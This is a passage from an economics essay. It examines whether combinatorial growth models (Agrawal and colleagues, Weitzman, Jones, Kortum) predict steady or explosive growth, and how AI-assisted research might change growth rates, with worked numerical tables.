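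The chapter gives no date for the explosion. The dates below do not come from it but from solving its equation for an economy that starts with 2 percent growth. With φ = 1 and a fixed number of researchers, the time to reach infinity is

−((e^x − 1)/(0.02·x))·ln(1 − e^(−x)) years

where x now stands for its starting value, θ·A₀·ln 2. The table adds the corresponding times for φ = 0.5, where the starting value is θ·A₀^0.5·ln 2:

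| Starting x | φ = 1, fixed number of researchers | φ = 0.5, fixed number of researchers | φ = 0.5, researchers growing 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 years | 149 years | 91 years |
| 0.1 | 124 years | about 1,600 years | 285 years |
| 0.01 | 232 years | about 16,000 years | 511 years |
| 0.001 | 346 years | about 160,000 years | 741 years |

In the first column, making θ ten times smaller delays the explosion by roughly a century. The explosion begins when x is around 1, so with a tenth of the θ the economy needs ten times the knowledge to get there, and at 2 percent growth a tenfold increase takes 115 years. For an economy that starts with 100 ideas, x = 0.01 means a θ of about 0.00014, which would look like zero in almost any measurement.

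The delay is much longer with φ = 0.5 and a fixed workforce. Growth slows first, and each tenfold cut in θ makes the delay about ten times longer. If x starts at 0.1, growth falls for about a thousand years, to 0.3 percent, before it starts to rise, and the singularity comes some 600 years later. Such an economy is explosive in the long run, but that is of little practical interest.

A growing workforce largely removes this protection. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, Jones's equation with φ = 0.5 gives steady growth of 2 percent, and x grows at about 1 percent a year. A tenfold reduction in θ then delays the explosion by about 230 years. If the explosion would take T years with a fixed workforce, it takes ln(1 + nT)/n years with a workforce that grows at rate n, as long as researchers do not duplicate one another's work. At 1 percent growth, a delay of about 1,600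 years shrinks to about 285.

Growth accelerates very abruptly near the singularity. Ord notes that when dA/dt is proportional to e^A, the stock stays below any hyperbola (the curve that a power law such as A² produces) until the last moment. The search model with φ = 1 has nearly the same shape. With x starting at 0.01, growth is still only 2.07 percent after a hundred years and 3 percent after two hundred. It reaches 6.7 percent in year 225 and 35 percent in year 231, and the equation breaks down eight months later.

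Growth has not exploded so far, which rules out a large θ but does not show that θ is currently zero. If a small, nonzero θ raised the growth rate from 2 to 2.07 percent over a century, growth would still look steady to an economist.

### How fast θ must fall

Agrawal and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that θ declines toward zero as the knowledge stock grows toward infinity. They argue that a larger stock means a larger and more complex space to search, and that this complexity will eventually overwhelm any discovery technology. They conclude that the model converges to Jones's equation. An AI breakthrough that raises θ would then temporarily speed up growth without changing the steady state.

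The conclusion does not follow from the assumption. The step from the search model to Jones's equation holds A fixed while θ goes to zero. In the economy, θ falls *because* A rises, and the extra factor (e^x − 1)/x depends on the product θ·A^φ. If θ falls more slowly than A^φ rises, both x and the factor still go to infinity.

To recover Jones's equation, θ must fall at least as fast as A^(−φ). If it falls faster, x goes to zero and the extra factor disappears. If it falls at exactly that rate, x stays constant and the factor only multiplies β by a fixed number, which leaves the steady-state growth rate unchanged. With φ = 0.5, θ must at least halve whenever the knowledge stock quadruples. If θ fell in proportion to A^(−0.4) instead, it would still tend to zero, but too slowly to prevent a singularity.

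A case close to the boundary shows how little separates the two outcomes. Let

θ = m·log₂(A)/A^φ

where m is a positive constant. This θ tends to zero, and it declines steadily once the stock is past a handful of ideas, so it satisfies the chapter's assumption. But θ·A^φ is now m·log₂(A), and 2 raised to that power is simply A^m. The equation becomes

dA/dt = β·L^λ·A^φ·(A^m − 1)/(m·log₂(A))

Apart from the logarithm, the exponent on A is m + φ instead of φ. The integral test implies a singularity whenever m + φ exceeds 1.

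For example, with φ = 0.5, m = 1, a fixed number of researchers and a stock of 100 ideas that initially grows at 2 percent, θ starts at 0.66. It falls to 0.02 at a million ideas and 0.00004 at a trillion. Growth still rises to 10 percent at 10,000 ideas and 67 percent at a million, and the stock reaches infinity after about 142 years.

If m is small enough that m + φ is below 1, the economy has a steady state, but its growth rate there is λn/(1−φ−m). With φ = 0.5, m = 0.25, no duplication and 1 percent growth in researchers, growth tends towards 4 percent instead of 2. So even when a vanishing θ prevents the explosion, steady-state growth can differ from the rate Jones's equation gives. An AI technology that raised m would permanently raise growth, which the chapter says a change in θ cannot do.

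The rugged landscape gives this result a more concrete meaning. Suppose researchers can use 100 ideas and start from a combination that works. Changing one element gives 100 variants, changing up to two gives 5,050 and changing up to three gives 166,750. All of these are a vanishing share of the 10^30 combinations available, and the share shrinks further as knowledge grows. But the number of variants within three changes rises with the cube of the number of accessible ideas. With φ = 0.5, that is A^1.5. If researchers could test all of them and a fixed share were useful, growth would explode, even though the response of discoveries to the total number of combinations would sink towards zero. Moving from one change at a time to three is a modest improvement in search compared with the size of the space. (It does assume that a researcher can run ever more tests a year, and the model sets no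 price on a test.)

How fast θ must fall also depends on φ, which AI is supposed to raise. Suppose θ falls in proportion to A^(−0.5). With φ = 0.5, the economy has a steady state. If better search tools lift φ to 0.6 and θ keeps falling as before, x grows in proportion to A^0.1 and the economy is on a path to a singularity, though perhaps a distant one. On the usual reading of the model, the same tools only raise steady-state growth from 2 to 2.5 percent.

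### Is a fast decline plausible?

Assuming that θ falls fast enough closes the gap in the argument mathematically, but the assumed speed needs defending. The size of the search space is a weaker defence than it seems, because the model already accounts for it through Z. With θ constant at 0.1, a rise in the stock from 100 to 10,000 ideas multiplies the number of combinations by about 10^27 and the number of discoveries by about a thousand, so the share of combinations that leads to a discovery drops by a factor of about 10^24. Even with a constant θ, then, researchers fall far behind the growing number of combinations. Jones's equation requires them to fall behind faster still, and "combinatorial explosion" alone doesn't establish that they do.

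θ could fall because nature limits the number of useful combinations. If that number is small and rises slowly, researchers will use the combinations up, and no search method can keep finding more. But the argument that growing complexity must lower θ assumes that the discovery technology stays fixed while the problem gets harder. Some new ideas are better algorithms, instruments and sources of data, which would hold θ up, at least for a time. The chapter doesn't estimate θ or how it changes with A, so we can't tell from it which effect is stronger.

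It is also not obvious that growth should eventually follow Jones's equation. Agrawal and colleagues quote Jones, who called the usual form of the equation elegant but saw "little reason to believe it is correct". Jones could imagine some ideas setting off a cascade of others, and could also imagine research unexpectedly stagnating for a long time. The search model produces a rising growth rate if θ is high and Jones's steady state if θ vanishes quickly, but its long-run prediction is the steady state because of an assumption about θ.

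The same assumption is harder to satisfy in *AI in Science* (2026), where the equation for generating ideas counts combinations of all A existing ideas, so φ is in effect 1. Agrawal and colleagues again let the elasticity go to zero, which makes the number of combinations a team can search proportional to A, as in Romer's equation. They acknowledge making "strong assumptions" to keep the equation linear. For those assumptions to hold as knowledge grows, the elasticity would have to at least halve every time A doubled.

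*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) keeps growth steady with a different assumption about AI. In its model, firms use both researchers and AI to combine ideas from different fields, and ideas that are further apart are harder to combine. To get a balanced growth path, the model assumes that the price of AI rises in proportion to the knowledge stock. AI then never becomes cheaper relative to researchers, and firms keep combining ideas that are the same distance apart. One possible justification the paper gives is that workers make the AI and never become more productive at it. If they did, AI would get cheaper relative to wages and the baseline argument for a steady path would no longer hold.

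### An "alternative route" to a singularity

The 2019 chapter ends by asking whether an economic singularity is coming, a term it takes from the economist William Nordhaus. In 2015 he used it for a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth caused by computing and artificial intelligence, which is a looser meaning than a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus noted that rapid progress was taking place in a fairly small part of the economy. It would speed up overall growth only if the products of that part replaced other goods and inputs on a large scale, which he judged highly unlikely from the evidence on substitution.

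Agrawal and colleagues suggest an "alternative route", through a broad change in how the economy produces knowledge. If AI makes it easier to find useful combinations in drug research, materials science, genomics and many other fields, growth can speed up without computers replacing everything else. They think any economic singularity would probably have to happen this way, because growth at the technological frontier depends on new knowledge. They do not predict a singularity, but they say AI could alter the production of knowledge "perhaps modestly, perhaps dramatically", and they expect effects on growth "at least along the transition path to the steady state".

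If θ falls as fast as Jones's equation requires, this route leads only to a temporary acceleration. A singularity of either kind requires θ to stay positive or fall more slowly than that, or a change outside the equation, such as AI systems that add to the number of researchers. The route proposed at the end of the chapter can therefore lead to a singularity only if the chapter's earlier assumption about θ is wrong.

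Agrawal and colleagues' second reason for that assumption is that unbounded growth would mean the breakdown of any reasonable growth model and of the normal workings of any actual economy. This is a good reason to doubt that the equation holds for ever, but a weaker reason to believe that a fall in θ is what will stop it holding, or that θ will fall before growth has risen much. Ord compares singularities in such models to those in physics, where they indicate that some effect missing from the model must take over before the critical date. In the search model that effect could be a falling θ, but it could equally be the cost of testing, the time that experiments take or a shortage of people and materials. Each would stop the acceleration at a different point, and only some would return the economy to its original growth rate.

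## How growth models keep combinations from exploding

A model can avoid a combinatorial explosion without assuming that θ falls to zero. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) assumes that research costs money, so an economy soon has more possible ideas than it can afford to develop. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) assumes that researchers can evaluate every combination but that very good ones are extremely rare. Either assumption can produce a steady state, but growth fades away in a model that includes both.

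### When ideas outnumber the money to develop them

Weitzman compares research to an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties to breed better ones. Ideas combine in pairs, and each pair that nobody has tried is a "seed idea". When the stock rises from 100 to 110 ideas, the number of pairs rises from 4,950 to 5,995, so researchers have 1,045 new seed ideas.

Turning a seed idea into a usable one takes money, and the attempt may still fail. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model as follows. An economy with output Y spends a share s of it on research and divides the money among H seed ideas. Each one succeeds with probability π(sY/H), so the number of useful new ideas is

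H·π(sY/H)

The function π is zero without spending and rises with spending, but with no increasing returns, and it never exceeds 1.

Suppose, for example, that spending x million dollars on a seed idea gives it a success probability of 0.01·(1 − e^(−x)). A research budget of $1 billion then has these results:

| Seed ideas | Spending on each | Useful ideas | Cost per useful idea |
|---|---|---|---|
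| 100 | $10 million | 1.0 | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 6.3 | $158 million |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | 9.5 | $105 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 10.0 | $100 million |

With 100 seed ideas, more money would achieve almost nothing because there is too little to spend it on. With a million, spending per seed idea is so small that adding more seed ideas would achieve almost nothing. When spending per seed idea, x, is small, π(x) is approximately π′(0)·x, where π′(0) is the chance of success per dollar for the first dollar spent. The number of useful ideas is then approximately H·π′(0)·sY/H = π′(0)·sY, which does not depend on H. The cost of a useful idea settles at 1/π′(0), which is $100 million in the example.

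In Weitzman's model, the share of pairs that prove useful falls just fast enough to keep growth exponential, because researchers spend less and less on each pair. In the continuous-time version, each new idea forms about A new pairs, and on average one of them succeeds. Many good pairs may remain, but there isn't enough money to develop them all.

### Weitzman's long-run growth rate

To find the growth rate, let output depend on capital and on labour, with ideas making labour more productive:

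Y = F(capital, A·L)

Doubling both inputs doubles output. If the economy invests a share i of its output in capital and a share s in research, then in a steady state with growth rate g, capital equals iY/g and A equals π′(0)·sY/g. Putting both into the production function and cancelling Y gives Weitzman's result, in Tsur and Zemel's notation:

g = F(i, s·L·π′(0))

If capital earns a third of income, as economists often assume, halving the cost of a useful idea multiplies g by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, so growth of 2 percent permanently rises to 3.2 percent. A higher β also makes research more productive in the search model of Agrawal and colleagues, but it has only a level effect.

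The formula includes the size of the workforce, L, which Tsur and Zemel hold constant. If L kept growing, the growth rate would keep rising too, and the model would have the same problem fitting the historical record as Romer's.

Tsur and Zemel also let people choose how much to spend on research. In the long run people choose a constant share, as Weitzman assumed, and the economy grows at (r − ρ)/σ, where r is the interest rate, ρ is people's impatience and σ is their reluctance to let consumption vary over time. With r = 5 percent, ρ = 2 percent and σ = 1.5, growth is 2 percent. Halving the cost of a useful idea raises r to 7.9 percent and growth to about 4 percent. Quadrupling the original cost lowers r to just below ρ, and growth stops. Even when r is high enough for growth, an economy that starts with too little capital may never do enough research to keep growing.

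Steady growth also depends on the cost of a useful idea staying constant once seed ideas are abundant. If we leave out capital, so that output is proportional to A, Weitzman's equation becomes Romer's, with an exponent of exactly 1. If the cost fell by 7 percent with every doubling of the stock of ideas, the exponent would be 1.1, and an economy starting at 2 percent growth would reach a singularity after 500 years. If the cost halved with every doubling, the singularity would come after 50 years. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that Weitzman also considered such cases, and that growth can halt if ideas become harder to combine or become infinite if they become easier to combine.

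Clancy's economy of a hundred ideas shows when the cost of testing begins to matter. Each test costs $1 million, and output is $21 trillion, as in the United States in 2020. The 1.6 million tests of round 6 would cost less than a tenth of output, but the 153 million tests of round 7 would cost seven times output. If the economy spent its whole output on research, it could run 21 million tests and find 210,000 useful ideas, twelve times the existing stock. If output then rose in proportion to the stock, growth would stay constant at about 1,200 percent a round. The figures are illustrative, but they show that limited resources can stop the growth rate from rising and still leave it enormous.

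Combinations hardly matter to Weitzman's long-run result. The formula for g does not include the number of pairs, and counting triples instead would give the same growth rate. Jones finds this "somewhat disappointing and puzzling". Weitzman himself presents it as the main theme, arguing that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to process ideas rather than to generate them. The result may well be right, but it means that combinations do not help explain why growth is 2 percent rather than 5.

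### The best of many draws

Weitzman counts useful ideas, each of which adds equally to the stock, while Jones considers how good they are. As Clancy puts it, the light bulb was valuable mainly because it gave better light than the candle, not because it gave people a second source of light. Jones calls each combination a recipe, treats its productivity as a random draw from a fixed distribution, and assumes that the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

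Let K be the number of recipes that researchers have evaluated, Z the productivity of the best one, and T(x) the tail probability, meaning the chance that a new recipe has a productivity of at least x. The best of K recipes falls short of x only if all of them do, so

Pr(Z ≤ x) = (1 − T(x))^K

Jones then looks at the product K·T(Z), the number of recipes times the chance that the next one beats the best so far. The probability that this product is at least m is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. The limit is the same for every continuous distribution. K·T(Z) therefore stops drifting and varies randomly around an average of 1. After a thousand recipes, the chance that the next one sets a record is roughly one in a thousand, and after a million it is roughly one in a million. (Temperature records work the same way. In an unchanging climate, the chance that today is the hottest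 of K days is 1/K.)

Suppose that the tail is exponential, so that T(x) = e^(−bx). Setting K·e^(−bZ) equal to 1 gives

Z = ln(K)/b

Each doubling of K adds the same fixed amount to Z. If K grew by a constant percentage each year, productivity would rise in a straight line and its growth rate would sink towards zero. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so

Z = N·ln(2)/b

Productivity is proportional to the number of ingredients, so it grows at the same percentage rate. The logarithm cancels the exponential, as it does in the search model at θ = 0, but here the cancellation comes from the rarity of good recipes rather than from an assumption about how well researchers search.

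For this to be steady growth, N has to grow at a steady rate, which Jones gets from his older equation with ingredients in place of ideas:

dN/dt = αR^λ N^φ, with φ below 1

R is the number of researchers and α is their productivity. If R grows at rate n, then N grows at λn/(1−φ) in the long run. The theorem explains only why steady growth in ingredients produces steady growth in productivity, while the condition φ < 1 keeps the ingredients from exploding. New ideas can serve as ingredients in Jones's model, but researchers evaluate them at a limited pace. If they evaluated every useful recipe as an ingredient as soon as they found it, N could follow one of the explosive equations.

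Jones extends the result to the Weibull distribution, whose tail is e^(−x^c). A higher c means a thinner tail. The best of K draws is now about (ln K)^(1/c), and productivity grows at

g = (1/c)·λn/(1−φ)

With c = 1 the tail is exponential. The normal distribution, or bell curve, behaves like c = 2, so productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. Clancy shows how quickly records become rare with a normal distribution. If the best recipe so far is average, half of all draws beat it. If it is one standard deviation above average, beating it takes about six draws, and at five standard deviations it takes more than 3 million. But 22 ingredients are enough to make 3.5 million recipes, and 77 are enough to make the roughly 10^23 recipes needed to reach ten standard deviations.

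### Thin tails and thick tails

Jones's theorem also covers the earlier model in Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). Researchers in the model sample new production techniques without combining anything, so K grows only as fast as the stock of past research. For productivity to grow exponentially, the distribution must have a Pareto tail, in which T(x) = x^(−p). The best of K draws is then about K^(1/p), and each doubling of K raises productivity by the same percentage. If K grows by 4 percent a year and p is 2, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. A Pareto tail is thick, meaning that enormous improvements are far less rare than with an exponential tail.

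In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) notes that econometric estimates generally put 1/p below 0.1. Doubling all past research would then raise productivity by at most about 7 percent. With such parameters, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of observed productivity growth.

In Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar's (2020) model, as Jones describes it, producers can make each good from any combination of the others, so N goods allow 2^N ways of making one. But only one new good appears in each period, so 2^N grows by a constant percentage, and productivity grows exponentially only if the tail is Pareto.

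Jones is uneasy about assuming a Pareto distribution. Economists usually explain Pareto distributions of city sizes or incomes as a result of growth, so it seems odd to need one as a cause. In his own model, a Pareto tail would make growth explosive. With 2^N draws, productivity is 2^(N/p), which is exponential in N, and N also grows exponentially. The growth rate of productivity therefore rises in proportion to N, and productivity grows double exponentially.

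The table below shows productivity growth in five economies that each start with 100 ingredients and add 2 percent more each year. For the two thickest tails, the growth rate depends on how widely recipes vary, so that variation is chosen to make growth start at 2 percent.

| Tail | Growth at the start | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 2% | 15% | 109% |
| Lognormal | 2% | 5.4% | 15% |
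| Exponential | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Normal | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gompertz | 0.46% | 0.32% | 0.24% |

In the lognormal case, the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has an even thinner tail than the normal. The theorem also covers distributions with a maximum, such as a best possible way of making light. Growth then ends as the economy approaches that maximum.

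Jones gives the exact condition for steady growth. For large x, the elasticity of T(x), meaning the percentage by which it falls when x rises by 1 percent, must behave like a power of x, say x^c. Productivity then grows at 1/c times the growth rate of N. The normal, exponential, Weibull, logistic and gamma distributions all meet this condition. Pareto and lognormal tails are too thick, because the elasticity is constant for the Pareto and rises only with the logarithm of x for the lognormal. The Gompertz tail is too thin, because its elasticity rises exponentially.

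Many familiar distributions qualify, so the result is less fragile than one that requires φ to equal exactly 1. The lognormal distribution is still a problem because it makes growth accelerate. Clancy defends the normal distribution by arguing that an average of many random influences tends to follow a bell curve, but the same reasoning gives a lognormal distribution if the influences multiply. For example, if an engine is 10 percent more efficient and an airframe is 10 percent lighter, their benefits plausibly multiply. Whether growth is steady or explosive can therefore depend on whether the contributions of ingredients add or multiply, which the theorem does not specify.

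### What patents and publications show

The models differ in how many improvements they predict. If researchers evaluate dK/dt new recipes a year and about one in K sets a record, the number of records a year is (dK/dt)/K, the growth rate of K. Like Kortum, Jones interprets these records as patents. In Kortum's steady state, K grows at a constant rate, so the number of patents a year is constant even though the number of researchers keeps rising. With K = 2^N, the number of patents a year is ln(2)·dN/dt, which grows as fast as N does. An exponential tail makes each improvement about the same absolute size, so improvements shrink in percentage terms and steady growth requires more and more of them.

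Kortum built his model to explain why American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, and foreign inventors brought the total to 390,000. Jones calculates that such an increase would have raised economic growth eightfold in Kortum's model, but no such rise in growth occurred. Kortum had acknowledged that American patents would show an upward trend if he counted foreign inventors. He left them out mainly because most of their patents did not come from American research. Jones replies that a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever people invented them.

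Because changes in patent law may also have made patents easier to get, Jones uses a count of "breakthrough" patents by Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), who used machine learning to find patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their yearly number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and about eightfold between 1980 and 2002. From 1950 to 2002 it grew by 3.9 percent a year, or 2 percent excluding computers and electronics. Patenting of all kinds rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before the main legal changes could have had much effect; the eight that declined included leather, railways and textile treatments. Academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970, depending on the database.

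These figures are strong evidence against a constant flow of valuable ideas, but much weaker evidence for thin tails. Kortum showed that the formula (dK/dt)/K holds for every tail, so a rising number of patents suggests only that K's growth rate is rising. The thin tail is a further inference from the fact that productivity growth did not rise as well. It holds only if each counted patent improved on the best existing technique. Publications are a particularly poor measure of such improvements, because a larger research workforce writes more papers whether or not they improve on anything.

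The timing of breakthrough patents fits neither model well. Their number collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 while research employment grew rapidly, and then shot up without a matching rise in economic growth. Jones points to long lags and measurement problems, and says the field needs better measures of ideas.

Other evidence fits the idea of small improvements better. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng 2025) cites work by Fort and colleagues showing that researchers now produce more patents each, while output grows less for a given amount of patenting. Teng also measures the ingredients of patented anti-allergic drugs by breaking each molecule into its functional groups, the chemical units that govern its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 percent recombined known groups and 13 percent introduced a new one, and new groups became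 rarer over time. In Teng's model, fitted to these data, recombination keeps growth going. Without it, growth would fall by 80 percent at first and eventually to zero.

Teng's evidence supports the importance of combinations but raises the question of whether N keeps growing exponentially, as Jones's model requires. The two measures don't match exactly, since an ingredient in Jones's model can be a whole invention, while a functional group is a much more basic part. Anti-allergic drugs are also a small part of technology.

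Thin tails also conflict with some facts about firms. If the best technique is only slightly better than the second best, its owner can charge only slightly more than competitors. In Jones's model, this advantage and the productivity differences between firms both shrink towards zero. A Pareto tail keeps both stable, which is one reason economists like it. Jones shows that an ideal planner could still sustain growth with thin tails, but in a standard market model the shrinking reward for innovation would make growth decline. He sees this as a reason to look for a better theory of competition, though one could also count it against thin tails.

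### Who evaluates all the recipes?

Researchers in Jones's model must evaluate an extraordinary number of recipes. With 100 ingredients and 2 percent growth, they add two ingredients a year, which quadruples the total number of recipes from 10^30. With 1,000 ingredients, they add twenty a year, and the total rises a millionfold annually. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most recipes at once and need time only for the good ones. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining billions of positions, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. If λ = 1 and φ = 0, the number of record-setting ideas per researcher is constant, which seems manageable.

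The chess example doesn't quite fit the model, however. A grandmaster can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar values. Jones's theorem assumes that each recipe's productivity is independent of the others', so learning about one recipe doesn't help to dismiss another. He expects the result to hold even if recipes that share ingredients are somewhat correlated, provided the correlation falls off quickly, but he leaves this for later work. That much correlation may not be enough for researchers to dismiss bad recipes quickly.

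If researchers have to pay for every evaluation, as in Weitzman's model, the steady state disappears. Clancy points out that research resources can grow only exponentially, while the number of recipes needed for steady growth rises much faster. The outcomes for two kinds of tail are:

| | Pareto tail | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sort all 2^N recipes for free | Growth rate rises without limit | Steady growth |
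| Each evaluation costs resources, which grow exponentially | Steady growth | Growth rate falls towards zero |

Constant growth over the past century is therefore compatible with very good ideas being either fairly common but resource-intensive to test, or extremely rare but possible to find without testing everything. A technology that let researchers sort good ideas from bad without using any resources would cause an explosion in the first case but only preserve existing growth in the second.

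### What AI could change

In Weitzman's model, AI raises growth mainly by lowering the cost of turning a seed idea into a usable one. A one-time reduction permanently raises the growth rate, for example from 2 to 3.2 percent. Growth explodes only if the cost keeps falling as knowledge accumulates. Generating more candidate ideas, such as a million new molecules, would achieve almost nothing because the economy already has more ideas than it can develop.

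In Jones's model, AI can raise α by helping researchers evaluate more ingredients. Doubling α raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, like doubling δ in Jones's older equation. With φ = 0.5, productivity ends up four times as high if the tail is exponential and twice as high if it is normal. A lasting rise in growth requires a higher φ or faster growth in R. R could grow faster if, for example, AI systems did the evaluating and their number grew faster than the human workforce.

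The shape of the tail also affects whether growth explodes. Suppose the human population is constant, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to output, λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. With an exponential tail, output is proportional to N, so dN/dt is proportional to N^1.5 and the economy has a singularity. With a normal tail, output is proportional only to the square root of N, so dN/dt is proportional to N and growth stays exponential.

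AI might also let researchers skip bad recipes. If a laboratory has run a million tests and then gets a system that discards 999 of every 1,000 candidates at no cost, without losing any good ones, each new test is equivalent to a thousand old ones. With an exponential tail, the best result from another million tests would be about 50 percent better than the old one. A second thousandfold improvement in screening would add 33 percent, and a third 25 percent. With a Pareto tail and p = 10, each thousandfold improvement would double productivity. Better prediction therefore has diminishing returns when the tail is thin, even if prediction keeps improving at the same pace.

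Jones proposes that the distribution covers every technology that anyone could ever invent. If so, no AI system can change it. He notes that smartphones could not be made before semiconductors, but their place in the distribution was always the same. Kortum suggests an alternative in which successful research creates general knowledge and shifts the distribution that later researchers draw from. AI could speed up these shifts, and they would add to growth in a way that Jones's fixed distribution rules out.

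Even if the distribution is fixed, the historical record covers only the part that researchers have already reached. A tail that has looked exponential up to today's best techniques could be thicker further out, and growth would then accelerate even if N kept growing at the same rate. The tail could also be thinner or end at a physical maximum, and then even a much faster search would bring smaller and smaller improvements.

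## The case for studying steady-state growth rates, and the objections to it

Weitzman argues that the cost of research prevents an explosion, and Jones argues that the rarity of very good ideas does. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues instead exclude explosive growth by limiting what they study. They write in a footnote that, "as a disciplining device", they consider only changes in the steady-state growth rate. Economists use the phrase for a rule that stops modellers from choosing assumptions to get the result they want. Agrawal and colleagues can adopt this rule without holding that explosive growth is impossible.

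The footnote was already in the draft that Agrawal and colleagues circulated in September 2025. In the footnote, they also write that they would regard a doubling of the growth rate from 2 to 4 percent as transformational, because even small improvements in long-term growth have been so hard to achieve.

### The size of a doubling

Income that grows 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years and increases 2.7-fold in 50 years. At 4 percent a year, it doubles every 18 years and increases 7.1-fold in 50 years.

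After a decade, the faster economy is already 21 percent richer. Daron Acemoglu, whom Agrawal and colleagues cite as the leading sceptic, estimates that AI will add at most 0.9 percent to output over ten years. He leaves out AI's effects on science because he thinks large advances there are unlikely within that time. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a thought experiment by Jones in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) asks whether the world economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth above that 30 percent threshold, which an economy could pass without its growth rate rising for ever.

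| Growth a year | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 117 |
| 30% | 14 | about 500,000 |

Growth rates can still be very high when only steady states are studied. In Romer's equation, a fifteenfold rise in research productivity turns 2 percent growth into a steady 30 percent. The choice of 4 percent as a benchmark is a separate judgement based on history rather than on the model.

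### A drug search in four stages

The model in *AI in Science* divides research into generating a question, generating an idea, generating designs and testing them. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate it with a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein.

In each period the team comes up with a question with probability α, perhaps because it notices that no known molecule binds to the protein. If it has a question, it finds an idea worth pursuing with probability βA, which rises with the knowledge stock. The idea tells the team what kind of molecule to look for. An AI system then proposes candidates, each of which works with probability γ, and each scientist can run δ tests per period. (Economists reuse Greek letters freely, and these four are unrelated to the α, β, γ and δ of the earlier models.) The number of new ideas per scientist is

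(dA/dt)/S = α × βA × γ × δ

Dividing by A gives research productivity, ω = αβγδ. The growth rate of knowledge is ωS, exactly as in Romer's equation.

Suppose an economy has 100 ideas and 400 scientists. In a given year a team has a 50 percent chance of finding a question and then a 10 percent chance of finding an idea. One candidate molecule in a hundred works, and a scientist can run ten tests a year. A team that has an idea needs 100 tests on average, so it employs ten scientists, and the economy has 40 such teams. Each has a 5 percent chance of a success in any year. Together they add two ideas a year to the stock of 100, which is 2 percent growth. (Most teams have nothing to test in most years. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and accept it for simplicity.)

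If a better AI system doubles the share of candidates that work, a team needs only 50 tests and five scientists, so the same 400 people can form 80 teams. They find four ideas a year, and growth doubles to 4 percent. Each team is no more likely to succeed than before, but growth rises because the freed scientists start new teams and those teams discover different things. If the extra teams often duplicated the work of others, so that Jones's λ was 0.5 instead of 1, growth would rise only to 2.8 percent.

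AI can also help at other stages, including the question stage. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan on judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The defendant's appearance predicts the decision well, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people who compared the altered pictures with the originals noticed differences in how well groomed and how full-faced the defendants looked. Researchers can now test both features as hypotheses. In the model, such a tool raises α.

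Because the stages multiply, doubling any one of them doubles ω, and doubling all four raises it sixteenfold. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, adds that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. His example is drug discovery, where AI has transformed the design of molecules but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. Multiplying the stages describes such a bottleneck poorly, however. In the formula, slow testing lowers the starting level of ω, yet a hundredfold improvement in γ still raises ω a hundredfold. A real bottleneck would reduce the percentage gain from better designs, and capturing that requires a model with weak links.

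### From combinations to a straight line

The A in βA comes from combinatorial search. A team with A ideas can combine them in 2^A − 1 ways, but can search only

J = ((2^A)^θ − 1)/θ

of them. Agrawal and colleagues let θ go to zero, which turns J into ln(2)·A, or about 0.69 combinations for each existing idea. With 100 ideas, the team can search 69 of the roughly 10^30 possible combinations, and with 200 ideas it can search 139. If each has the same small chance of yielding a good idea, the team's chance of success is roughly proportional to A. Better AI search then raises β, and with it a constant growth rate.

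AI therefore has a narrower role in this model than in the 2019 chapter, where Agrawal and colleagues expected deep learning to raise θ and so let researchers search a larger part of the space. In the later model, θ has gone to zero before AI is introduced, so AI can help the team choose a better set of 69 combinations but can't raise the number it searches to a thousand.

The straight line is also an approximation. The exact probability of finding an idea is 1 − e^(−βA), which is close to βA when βA is small but never exceeds 1. In the example, βA starts at 0.1, and the exact formula gives growth of 1.9 percent at first, 1.5 percent after a century and 0.9 percent after two. If AI doubles γ, growth starts at 3.8 percent but falls to 1.8 percent after a century, because the economy uses up the room for improvement faster. Taken literally, then, the model has no steady state with positive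 growth. This is easy to fix by assuming that a team keeps every good idea it finds in a period instead of stopping at the first, which makes the expected number exactly βA. Still, the example shows how much effort it takes to keep the exponent on A at exactly 1.

### Testing the reasons for the restriction

The word "trivial" in the footnote points to a fair complaint about explosive models. If growth explodes at every fixed θ above zero, a modeller can't use the explosion to tell which θ is right, and has learned little about AI. But the date of the explosion is informative because it does depend on θ. In the search model, it ranges from a few decades to well over a hundred thousand years. Economists also usually have more confidence in a result that holds when the parameters change. Here the doubt should be about the assumptions that all the explosive settings share, such as tests that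 cost nothing.

A modeller can produce steady growth just as easily, by letting θ go to zero. We therefore can't choose between the assumptions by how easily their results are derived. An estimate of θ would help us choose, but neither chapter provides one.

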